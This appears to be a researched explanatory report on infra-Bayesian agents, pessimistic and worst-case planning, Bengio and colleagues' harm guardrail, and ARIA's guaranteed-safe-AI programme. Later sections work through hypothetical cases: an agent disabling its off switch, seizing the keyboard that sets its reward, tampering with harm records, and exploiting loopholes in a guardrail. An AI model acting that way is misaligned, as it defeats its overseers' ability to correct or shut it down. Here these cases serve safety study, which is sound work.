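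In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Kosoy argues that an agent may touch the stove because it is exploring, and that scientists playing with chemicals might once have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi replies that this agent has already been burned many times, and that it is odd for the weather to remove the guarantee that the agent will avoid the stove.

Kosoy accepts that a regret bound alone does not rule out touching the stove, but expects natural algorithms to avoid it. Such an algorithm picks a law that fits the evidence and follows the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible law made that worthwhile. This assumes that the policy is also reasonable in environments other than the worst one the law allows. Kosoy first suggested requiring the agent to converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true law. But two laws can be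 true at once, one more specific than the other, and they may have no optimal policy in common. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior might have to touch the stove sometimes, because it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

Kosoy's answer to the realizability problem is that the agent's class need not contain the truth, only a useful coarsening of it, like the small model that merged a sound machine and a worn one. How fine the coarsening must be depends on the stakes. In the square-free example, a law about multiples of 4 alone would prevent the bad habit. If the penalty for each 1 were 10 instead of 3, that law would leave a loss of 1.42 a step unexplained. This is more than the bad action loses, so the agent would need the multiples of 9 as well.

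Kosoy thinks it natural to assume that a rich but manageable prior over such laws exists, and points to deep learning, where simple algorithms work across many domains. Matolcsi agrees that infra-Bayesianism offers better guarantees than classical theory, but doubts that anyone can meaningfully say which laws would be detailed enough for the real world and still fit inside the agent.

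## How have infra-Bayesian agents performed in experiments?

Infra-Bayesianism has developed mostly through proofs. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it on small problems with a single state. The agent did much better than a Bayesian agent whose prior was badly wrong and no better than one whose prior was right. In mostly safe worlds, it did worse than the Bayesian agent.

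### How the agent stores and uses its beliefs

The agent stores only the corner points of each hypothesis, because the worst case always occurs at one of them. Each corner point is an affine measure (a scaled distribution with an offset), and the agent updates each one separately.

For a bandit, each distribution is a weighted mixture of fixed reward probabilities. The order of past rewards does not matter, so the agent remembers only the number of pulls of each arm, N, and the number of rewards, R. A mixture with weights c_i on the probabilities p_i gives a particular sequence of results the probability

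Σ c_i × p_i^R × (1 − p_i)^(N − R).

Suppose an arm gives a reward with probability 0.3 or 0.7, the agent gives the two possibilities equal weight, and it sees two rewards in three pulls. Multiplying each weight by the likelihood of those pulls gives 0.5 × 0.063 and 0.5 × 0.147, which normalize to new weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The predicted chance of a reward on the next pull is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58.

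At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It computes the worst-case expected reward of each policy on a finite list, which can include randomised policies.
2. It chooses the policy with the highest result and draws an action from it.
3. It observes the outcome, updates each affine measure and renormalises.

The program passes the chosen policy to the environment along with the action, so researchers can also test environments that respond to the policy.

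An infra-Bayesian agent with only one affine measure should behave exactly like a Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-armed bandits, giving both agents the same hypotheses, uniform prior and random numbers. The two agents made the same choices and had the same regret. The mathematics already implied this result, so the test mainly shows that the program works.

### Two arms with known ranges

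In the next test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities within these ranges before every pull, so past results don't help predict the next one.

The worst case is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one corner of the allowed region. Arm 1 is better at only one of the four corners, where the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. They grant that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also choose arm 2, but argue that the ranges alone do not determine which prior a Bayesian should use.

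They also report that the infra-Bayesian agent has a lower worst-case regret than the classical one. Regret here is measured against the better arm at the true probabilities:

| Policy | Worst average reward | Largest regret per pull |
|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Always arm 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Arm 1 with probability 37.5%, otherwise arm 2 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The last row is the minimax regret policy, assuming that the process cannot see which arm the agent is about to pull. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses a different policy because it maximises worst-case reward. As a side effect, it has lower regret than an agent that always pulls arm 1.

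The agent keeps pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 continues to give higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues defend this by pointing out that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switched. But the agent is this rigid only because it has a single law. If it also considered a law under which every pull of arm 1 has at least a 0.6 probability of reward, and used a learning algorithm like Appel and Kosoy's, it would have a reason to try arm 1 and could return to arm 2 if the rewards fell short.

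### An arm that might be catastrophic

Aryal and colleagues then built what they call a trap bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The agent can continue after that loss, so this is not strictly a trap.

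The agents have ordinary prior probabilities for which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agent also has a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such prior and instead evaluates each arm by the worse of the two kinds of world.

The published results are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull and runs of 100 pulls. In a risky world, the dangerous arm's average reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's. Each pull of the dangerous arm therefore adds 9.6 to the expected regret, and pulling it for all 100 pulls gives 960.

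| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
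| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The greedy Bayesian always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Thompson sampling instead draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true, which makes the agent explore. This exploration hardly helped when the prior was wrong.

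In the typical risky run, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the dangerous arm once, sees signs that it gives higher rewards than the safe arm, and avoids it from then on. In an unlucky run, the dangerous arm gives low rewards at first, so the agent mistakes it for the safe one and pulls it at least 15 times.

The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulls the dangerous arm until the first catastrophe. A catastrophe gives a reward of −1,000, which is impossible in a safe world, so one is enough to correct the prior. With a 1% chance per pull, the chance of a catastrophe within 100 pulls is 63%, close to the 65% in the table. Because regret here counts the expected loss from each pull, it is highest in the runs where no catastrophe happened and the agent never stopped pulling the dangerous arm.

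This happens only if the prior is very wrong. Once a greedy Bayesian knows which arm yields more, it expects a reward of 0.7 − 10q from that arm, where q is the probability it assigns to the world being risky. This is above 0.3 only if q is below 4%. A Bayesian that started with equal probabilities for safe and risky worlds would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment therefore compares infra-Bayesianism with a prior that few designers would choose if they took the danger seriously.

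### The cost of caution

When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, which corresponds to choosing the worse arm in 99 pulls out of 100. The greedy Bayesian with the right prior had a median regret of 0.4. The median barely reflects the rare risky worlds, but they would add only about 6 to the Bayesian's average regret (1% of a regret of roughly 610).

The infra-Bayesian agent never learns whether the other arm is dangerous, because it pulls only the safe arm, so its regret in a safe world grows by 0.4 with every pull. An agent that pulls the better-paying arm until the first catastrophe takes 100 pulls on average to reach one in a risky world, so its expected regret there is at most about 960, however long the game lasts. If the game lasts more than about 2,400 pulls, this second agent has the smaller worst-case regret, but it would still be a poor choice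 if a catastrophe ended the game.

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds are linear in the number of steps. This is compatible with the √T bounds of Kosoy and Pathak, who measure regret against what the true hypothesis guarantees. An agent that treats "safe or risky" as a single hypothesis can guarantee only about 0.3 per pull, which it earns. If "safe" were a separate hypothesis, it would guarantee 0.7 per pull, and an agent with low regret on every hypothesis would have to test the higher-reward arm at some point.

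### Wrong weights or wrong hypotheses?

Aryal and colleagues present infra-Bayesianism as an answer to the failure of realizability, but the trap bandit does not test this failure, because the Bayesian agent's hypotheses include both safe and risky worlds. The agent is misspecified only in the looser sense that its prior gives these worlds the wrong weights, and one catastrophe is enough to correct them.

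Neither agent has a hypothesis in which the arm that pays less is the dangerous one. If it were, the infra-Bayesian agent would still avoid the better-paying arm and pull the dangerous one until the first catastrophe, for an average of about 63 of the 100 pulls. The Bayesian with the 1% prior would mostly pull the better-paying arm, which would now be safe. The agents' results would be roughly reversed, because planning for the worst case in a set of hypotheses protects an agent only from dangers that the set includes.

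A test of non-realizability would need an environment that no single hypothesis fully describes, such as one where the chance of catastrophe follows a complicated pattern over time. The infra-Bayesian agent could then use a law that bounds that chance without specifying its exact value. The test with known ranges comes closer, since the probabilities can vary in ways the agent never models, but the agent has nothing to learn in that test.

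### Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor

Aryal and colleagues also tested agents on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box, $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and a predictor that can be wrong. The predictor has access to the agent's policy, including any randomisation, but not to the action the agent draws from it.

Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box (or "one-boxes") and α the predictor's accuracy, from 0.5 for pure guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. The predictor expects one-boxing with probability

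p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The agent gets $10 with this probability, plus $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so its expected reward is

10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p).

Raising p from 0 to 1 changes this by 10(2α − 1) − 1 = 20α − 11. The agent should therefore always one-box if α is above 0.55 and always two-box if it is below.

| Predictor's accuracy | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
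| 0.5 | $5 | $6 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.9 | $9 | $2 |
| 1 | $10 | $1 |

The threshold depends on the amounts in the boxes. With the traditional $1,000 and $1 million, one-boxing is better if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005.

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at every predictor accuracy tested. Aryal and colleagues contrast it with causal decision theory, which recommends taking both boxes because the choice cannot change what is already inside them. Evidential decision theory, which treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, also recommends taking only one box, but Aryal and colleagues argue that it does so for the wrong reason and can recommend the wrong choice in similar problems.

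However, the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. It also had no Knightian uncertainty about the predictor, so planning for the worst case did not contribute to its success. Any planner that knew the formula above and compared whole policies would have made the same choices, though learning to do this from experience is harder.

### Why ordinary learners fail when the environment reads the policy

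*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learning in an extended MDP, where transitions and rewards can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its action.

Their example of autonomous cars is similar to that of the delivery robot whose colleagues step in ahead of it. In a trial that randomly assigns careful or aggressive driving to each day, careful driving does better because it leads to fewer accidents. But once the cars always drive carefully, other drivers cut in, and journeys take much longer than in the trial.

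Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Q-learning is the best-known example. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 if the predictor expects it and 0 otherwise, while two-boxing pays 5 more in either case. The predictor expects one-boxing with the same probability that the agent's policy gives it:

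| Probability of one-boxing | Average reward when the agent one-boxes | Average reward when it two-boxes | Average reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Whatever its current policy, the learner finds that two-boxing gives 5 more reward than one-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. This lowers the reward from both actions but not the difference between them. The learner ends up with a reward of 5 when it could have had 10, even though its estimates of the two actions' values are accurate for the policy it follows.

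Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that a value-based learner can only settle on a ratifiable policy, provided that its estimates become accurate and it eventually always takes the action that looks best. In Newcomb's problem, including the version that Aryal and colleagues used, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time. In that version, with a 90% accurate predictor, a value-based learner that settled on a policy would therefore get $2 instead of $9.

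The result depends on the predictor reading the agent's policy rather than its action. If the predictor foresees the action, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary MDP. The box is then full more often when the agent one-boxes, and a learner can discover this from its rewards. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can randomise its actions while a predictor reads the probabilities from its source code.

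Some learners never settle on a policy in Death in Damascus, a problem where the agent chooses between two cities and gets a reward of 10 if it avoids the one where Death is waiting. Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. Always choosing the same city earns nothing. Tossing a fair coin earns 5 on average and is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that takes the action it estimates is best, except for occasional random exploration, never tosses a fair coin, so it cannot settle on any policy.

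A softmax learner, which randomises more evenly when its estimates are close, can do better. In an asymmetric version of the problem, where the best policy is to choose one city two thirds of the time, it reliably found that policy if the designers reduced its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues built a three-action problem in which such a learner almost surely never settles on a policy. The only ratifiable policy there chooses each action with equal probability, and whenever the learner comes close to it, what it learns moves it away again.

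These failures may be less severe in practice. Bell and colleagues note that most of a car's surroundings respond only to what the car does, and that some value-based learners find the best policy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the probabilities of their moves.

An agent can avoid the problem by learning the value of whole policies instead of single actions. The infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies, but it has not yet been shown to do so while learning how the predictor works. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) takes another approach. It judges an agent by the rewards it actually obtains and does not define what it would have received from other options. The paper proves that agents that are rational by its definition learn to one-box.

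### Problems with more than one step

All of these infra-Bayesian experiments use problems with a single state, so the agent never has to plan ahead. They leave out most of the difficulties of robust planning, such as errors in one state that are linked to errors in another. The program also handles only a finite number of outcomes and a small number of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues say some work on multi-step problems is under way and leave open how to combine the method with neural networks.

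As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested an infra-Bayesian agent on a multi-step problem. The recent theoretical work by Kosoy and Pathak also concerns bandits, which they regard as a stepping stone to more complex problems.

The closest multi-step experiment comes from machine-learning research on credal sets. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses one parameter for how much weight the agent gives to bad outcomes under a model, and another for the size of the credal set. In a case study on sequential decisions, the method showed the same kind of safe behaviour as specialised reinforcement learning methods.

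An agent can build a credal set without a prior by keeping every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one. For example, the delivery robot could keep every value of p whose likelihood is at least a tenth of the highest. If the lift comes on 5 of 10 waits, the set runs from about 0.20 to 0.80, and a maximin robot takes the ramp. After 50 successes in 100 waits, the set runs from 0.39 to 0.61, and the robot waits for the lift. Unlike the infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit, this robot becomes less cautious as it gathers data. But as with a Bayesian posterior, the set shrinks even when every model on the list is wrong.

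## What would robustness to wrong models contribute to AI safety?

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Some safety researchers want agents that stay reliable when their world models are wrong, because a powerful system is likely to meet situations that nobody anticipated.

### The case for robustness

Developers usually judge an AI system's safety by testing it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, because relying on them means assuming that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably has a low failure rate on similar roads, but the rate may rise if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. A worst-case guarantee would still hold if the set of models it covers includes one in which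 drivers are that aggressive.

Doubt about its model can also give an agent a reason to be careful, which it would lack if it trusted its best estimate. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, want an advanced agent to avoid new courses of action until it is quite sure that its model applies to them.

Kosoy argues that an agent that shares the world with people and other AI systems can never have a complete model of it. Infra-Bayesianism grew out of Kosoy's learning-theoretic alignment agenda, which aims to prove mathematical statements about how an AI system behaves over time in an unknown environment. Kosoy told AXRP that anyone who wants provable alignment will have to deal with non-realizability. For example, an AI system that improves itself needs a model of itself. If this model were perfect, the system could look up its own next action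 and do the opposite, which would make the model wrong.

A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questions whether an agent must be able to compute a hypothesis to learn it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But the learner can ask about a network in which every pair is linked. With 50 points, the first function returns 50 and the second returns 1, so one question is enough to tell them apart. A respondent accepts the example but calls such cases contrived, and considers it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

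### Robust agents still need good models

An agent that plans for many models may still need an accurate one. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that is told how its environment has changed and chooses a policy to suit. They prove that if the agent's regret against the best policy is low under a wide enough range of changes, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model. Such a model describes what would happen if someone intervened on anything that affects the reward.

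Suppose a robot earns 1 for choosing a lift that works, 0 for choosing one that doesn't, and 0.6 for taking the ramp. An engineer promises to make the lift work with probability q and otherwise to leave it alone. If the robot switches from the ramp to the lift at q = 0.5, it acts as though the lift works by itself with a probability p such that

0.5 + 0.5p = 0.6, which gives p = 0.2.

Choosing well under other interventions requires some knowledge of causes. For example, an indicator light may usually be on when the lift works. A robot that still chooses well after someone covers the light must in effect know that the light doesn't power the lift.

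The theorem covers single decisions that affect only the reward, and it requires low regret under every change. A maximin robot that always takes the ramp earns 0.6 whether or not the lift works, and p can't be inferred from its choices. But its regret is 0.4 whenever the lift is certain to work. An agent with a safe option can therefore be safe without an accurate model, but it can't also perform well in every environment.

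### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that is known to be safe. The agent starts with a prior over a large class of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it:

1. lists its models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β
2. finds the policy with the best worst case over the models on the list
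3. draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were right
4. asks the mentor to act if that figure exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

Suppose the agent runs a chemical reactor that nobody has heated above 500°C. Its main model, with a probability of 98%, predicts a reward of 0.9 for overheating the reactor and 0.6 for normal operation. A second model makes the same prediction for normal operation, but predicts that all rewards stop forever once the temperature passes 500°C. A Bayesian agent expects at least 0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 0.88 from overheating, so it overheats the reactor. With β = 0.99, the pessimistic agent's list includes both models. The worst case for overheating is then 0, so the agent operates the reactor normally.

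Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem generalises this example. For any event that is simple enough to compute, their class of models includes a twin of the true model in which rewards stop forever once the event happens. Until then, the two models make identical predictions, so no data can lower the twin's probability relative to the true model's. As long as the twin stays on the list, the agent will not cause the event itself. The probability that it ever becomes the first to cause the event is at most

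(1 − β) / w,

where w is the twin's prior probability. If w is one in a million, keeping this risk below 1% takes a β of 0.99999999. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as its mentor and almost never asks for help. It can also earn more. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

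The theorem assumes realizability. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption almost harmless by including every computable environment, but that makes the calculations intractable. They also don't bound how long the agent takes to match its mentor, and they rely on the mentor not to cause a disaster. They offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) builds on this approach to check actions that another AI system proposes. Its guardrail keeps a posterior over theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that the action will cause harm. The guardrail blocks the action if any sufficiently plausible theory puts this probability above a limit.

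To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior probability and divides each one's probability by the running total so far. It ignores a theory if the result is below a threshold α. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Running total | Probability divided by running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 1 | 0.1% |
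| B | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 1% |
| C | 8% | 98% | 0.082 | 20% |
| D | 2% | 100% | 0.02 | 90% |

The probability of harm averaged over the posterior is 3.8%, so a guardrail that used this average would allow the action under a 5% limit. With α = 0.05, the cautious guardrail excludes only theory D, estimates the probability of harm at 20%, and blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. Suppose each of the four theories had a prior probability of 25%. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0125. The guardrail then includes theory D, and its estimate rises to 90%. If the designer accepts 70% confidence, α can be just under 0.075, and the estimate is 20%.

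The same trade-off appeared in their experiment, a bandit with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. The agent knows some features of each arm but not which features increase the reward, so it considers 1,024 theories. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. With α in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. Since each theory has a prior probability of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005, so low that the guardrail blocks almost everything.

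A limit on each action's risk can also permit a large total risk. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%.

Bengio and colleagues, like Cohen and Hutter, assume that the true theory has a nonzero prior probability. They list this assumption among their open problems and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the world. Infra-Bayesian laws are partial explanations, but nobody appears to have derived a harm bound from them.

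Research on related ideas was still receiving funding in 2026. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) lists the "Scientist AI" initiative at LawZero, with which Bengio is affiliated, among the funded projects.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader programme with three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings
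- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

They want the world model to allow for Knightian uncertainty, especially about people. An accurate model of a person would itself be a powerful AI system, and probably too complicated to inspect. They suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours instead, and cite Kosoy's work as one of the mathematical approaches available. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set, as in robust planning.

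One objection is that the world is too complex for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a safety guarantee can account for model error. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

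They also argue that an AI system could carry out dangerous plans reliably only if accurate world models were possible. This argument is less convincing, because the AI system might have a model that people cannot understand, and because preventing every kind of harm may take a better model than causing one kind. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

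*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but notes that they are still hard to build.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Kosoy's project, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", among the theory grants. The programme's organisers originally planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. They hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions.

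The plan has changed considerably. The programme cancelled its machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than expected and that general-purpose models seemed likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026 by Nora Ammann, a later director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

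The programme now concentrates on tools that help AI agents write formal proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects and has dropped a planned call for proposals on physical systems. Software suits formal proof because a program is much easier to model exactly than a power grid or a person. The change therefore moves the programme away from the environments where models are most likely to be wrong, at least for now. Ammann still wants the tools to handle Knightian uncertainty and eventually to cover physical systems. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

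### Robust pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent that plans for the worst tries to protect its own reward, which may not be what people need protected. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step until someone switches it off, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. It can leave its off switch alone or give up 20 units of reward to disable it permanently.

| Chance per step that someone switches the agent off | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it |
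|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 80 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 80 |

An agent that trusts a nominal model, in which there is a 0.1% chance that people will use the switch, leaves the switch alone. A robust agent that considers any chance up to 10% possible disables it, so uncertainty about people's behaviour has made this agent less safe.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem suggests that a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the switch alone if nobody had ever disabled it. Such an agent also considers a model in which disabling the switch ends all reward, so the worst case for disabling it is worse than 9.2. More generally, they prove that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event has no value to such an agent as a means to reward. But the theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event, so it would not apply to the switch if a technician had already disabled it once for repairs.

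The agent's reward may also be a poor measure of what people want, as when a language model exploits errors in its reward model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a safety specification can fail in the same way, because a measure that usually tracks harm can stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. They therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to optimise further. They also suggest verifying the system against several specifications when nobody is sure which is right.

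Pessimism can help if the agent is uncertain about where its reward comes from. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent whose operators type in its reward. Under one model, the reward is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard, and under another, it is how satisfied the operators are. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 under both models, while seizing the keyboard earns 1 under the first and 0 under the second. A Bayesian agent that gives the first model a probability of 90% seizes the keyboard, because it expects 0.9 from doing so. A pessimistic agent that considers both models judges each action by its worst case, so it does the work. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal, and it fails if the agent has no model in which the operators' satisfaction matters.

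Bengio and colleagues' guardrail has a similar problem with records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the theory that an action causes harm from the theory that someone will record harm. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories, so it can block a first attempt to tamper with the records, but only if the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

### Missing dangers and too much caution

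A guarantee covers only the possibilities in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified computer systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs could be correct and still offer no protection against these attacks, because they concerned the software. The infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit had the same limitation.

One remedy is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, a monitor checks whether conditions still match the world model. If they don't, the car switches to a backup system that has fewer safety requirements and makes weaker assumptions about the road. This works only if the monitor detects the change in time and the backup's assumptions hold.

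Adding more possibilities to the set makes overcaution worse. With enough imaginable disasters in the set, every action is rated dangerous, as happened with Bengio and colleagues' most cautious guardrail. Blocking every action can also cause harm when the system is driving a car on a motorway or controlling a power grid.

Cohen and Hutter deal with this paralysis by letting the agent ask its mentor, who must be available and competent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might also limit how much a guardrail overestimates harm. Kosoy's prior over laws also reduces the paralysis, but the agent may then accept a danger that its prior underweights.

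### The distance from large neural networks

The most capable AI systems are large neural networks, and none of these theories yet provides a practical way to make one safe. Infra-Bayesian agents have so far run only on problems with a single state. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the posterior over theories, but they warn that the agent might learn to find loopholes in this approximation. Such weaknesses can persist, as they did in the Go program that lost to new adversaries even after training against earlier ones.

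Guaranteed safe AI avoids part of this problem by checking what a network produces, which doesn't require knowing how the network works. If an AI system writes a program and a proof that the program is secure, a small, trusted proof checker can verify the proof. The AI system doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects faulty proofs.

Ammann hopes to use neural certificates for neural networks that control physical systems. One such certificate is a learned function that measures how far a power grid is from a stable state. If a computer can verify that this distance always shrinks while the network controls the grid, the grid is stable in the model. Finding such a function is hard, but AI can search for one, and checking the result is much easier. The certificate applies to the real grid only to the extent that the model describes it accurately.

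As AI does more of the proof work, people's main task becomes checking the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Ammann plans to have AI help with this too, by looking for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. How much AI can help depends partly on how well aligned it is, which Ammann lists among the programme's open questions.
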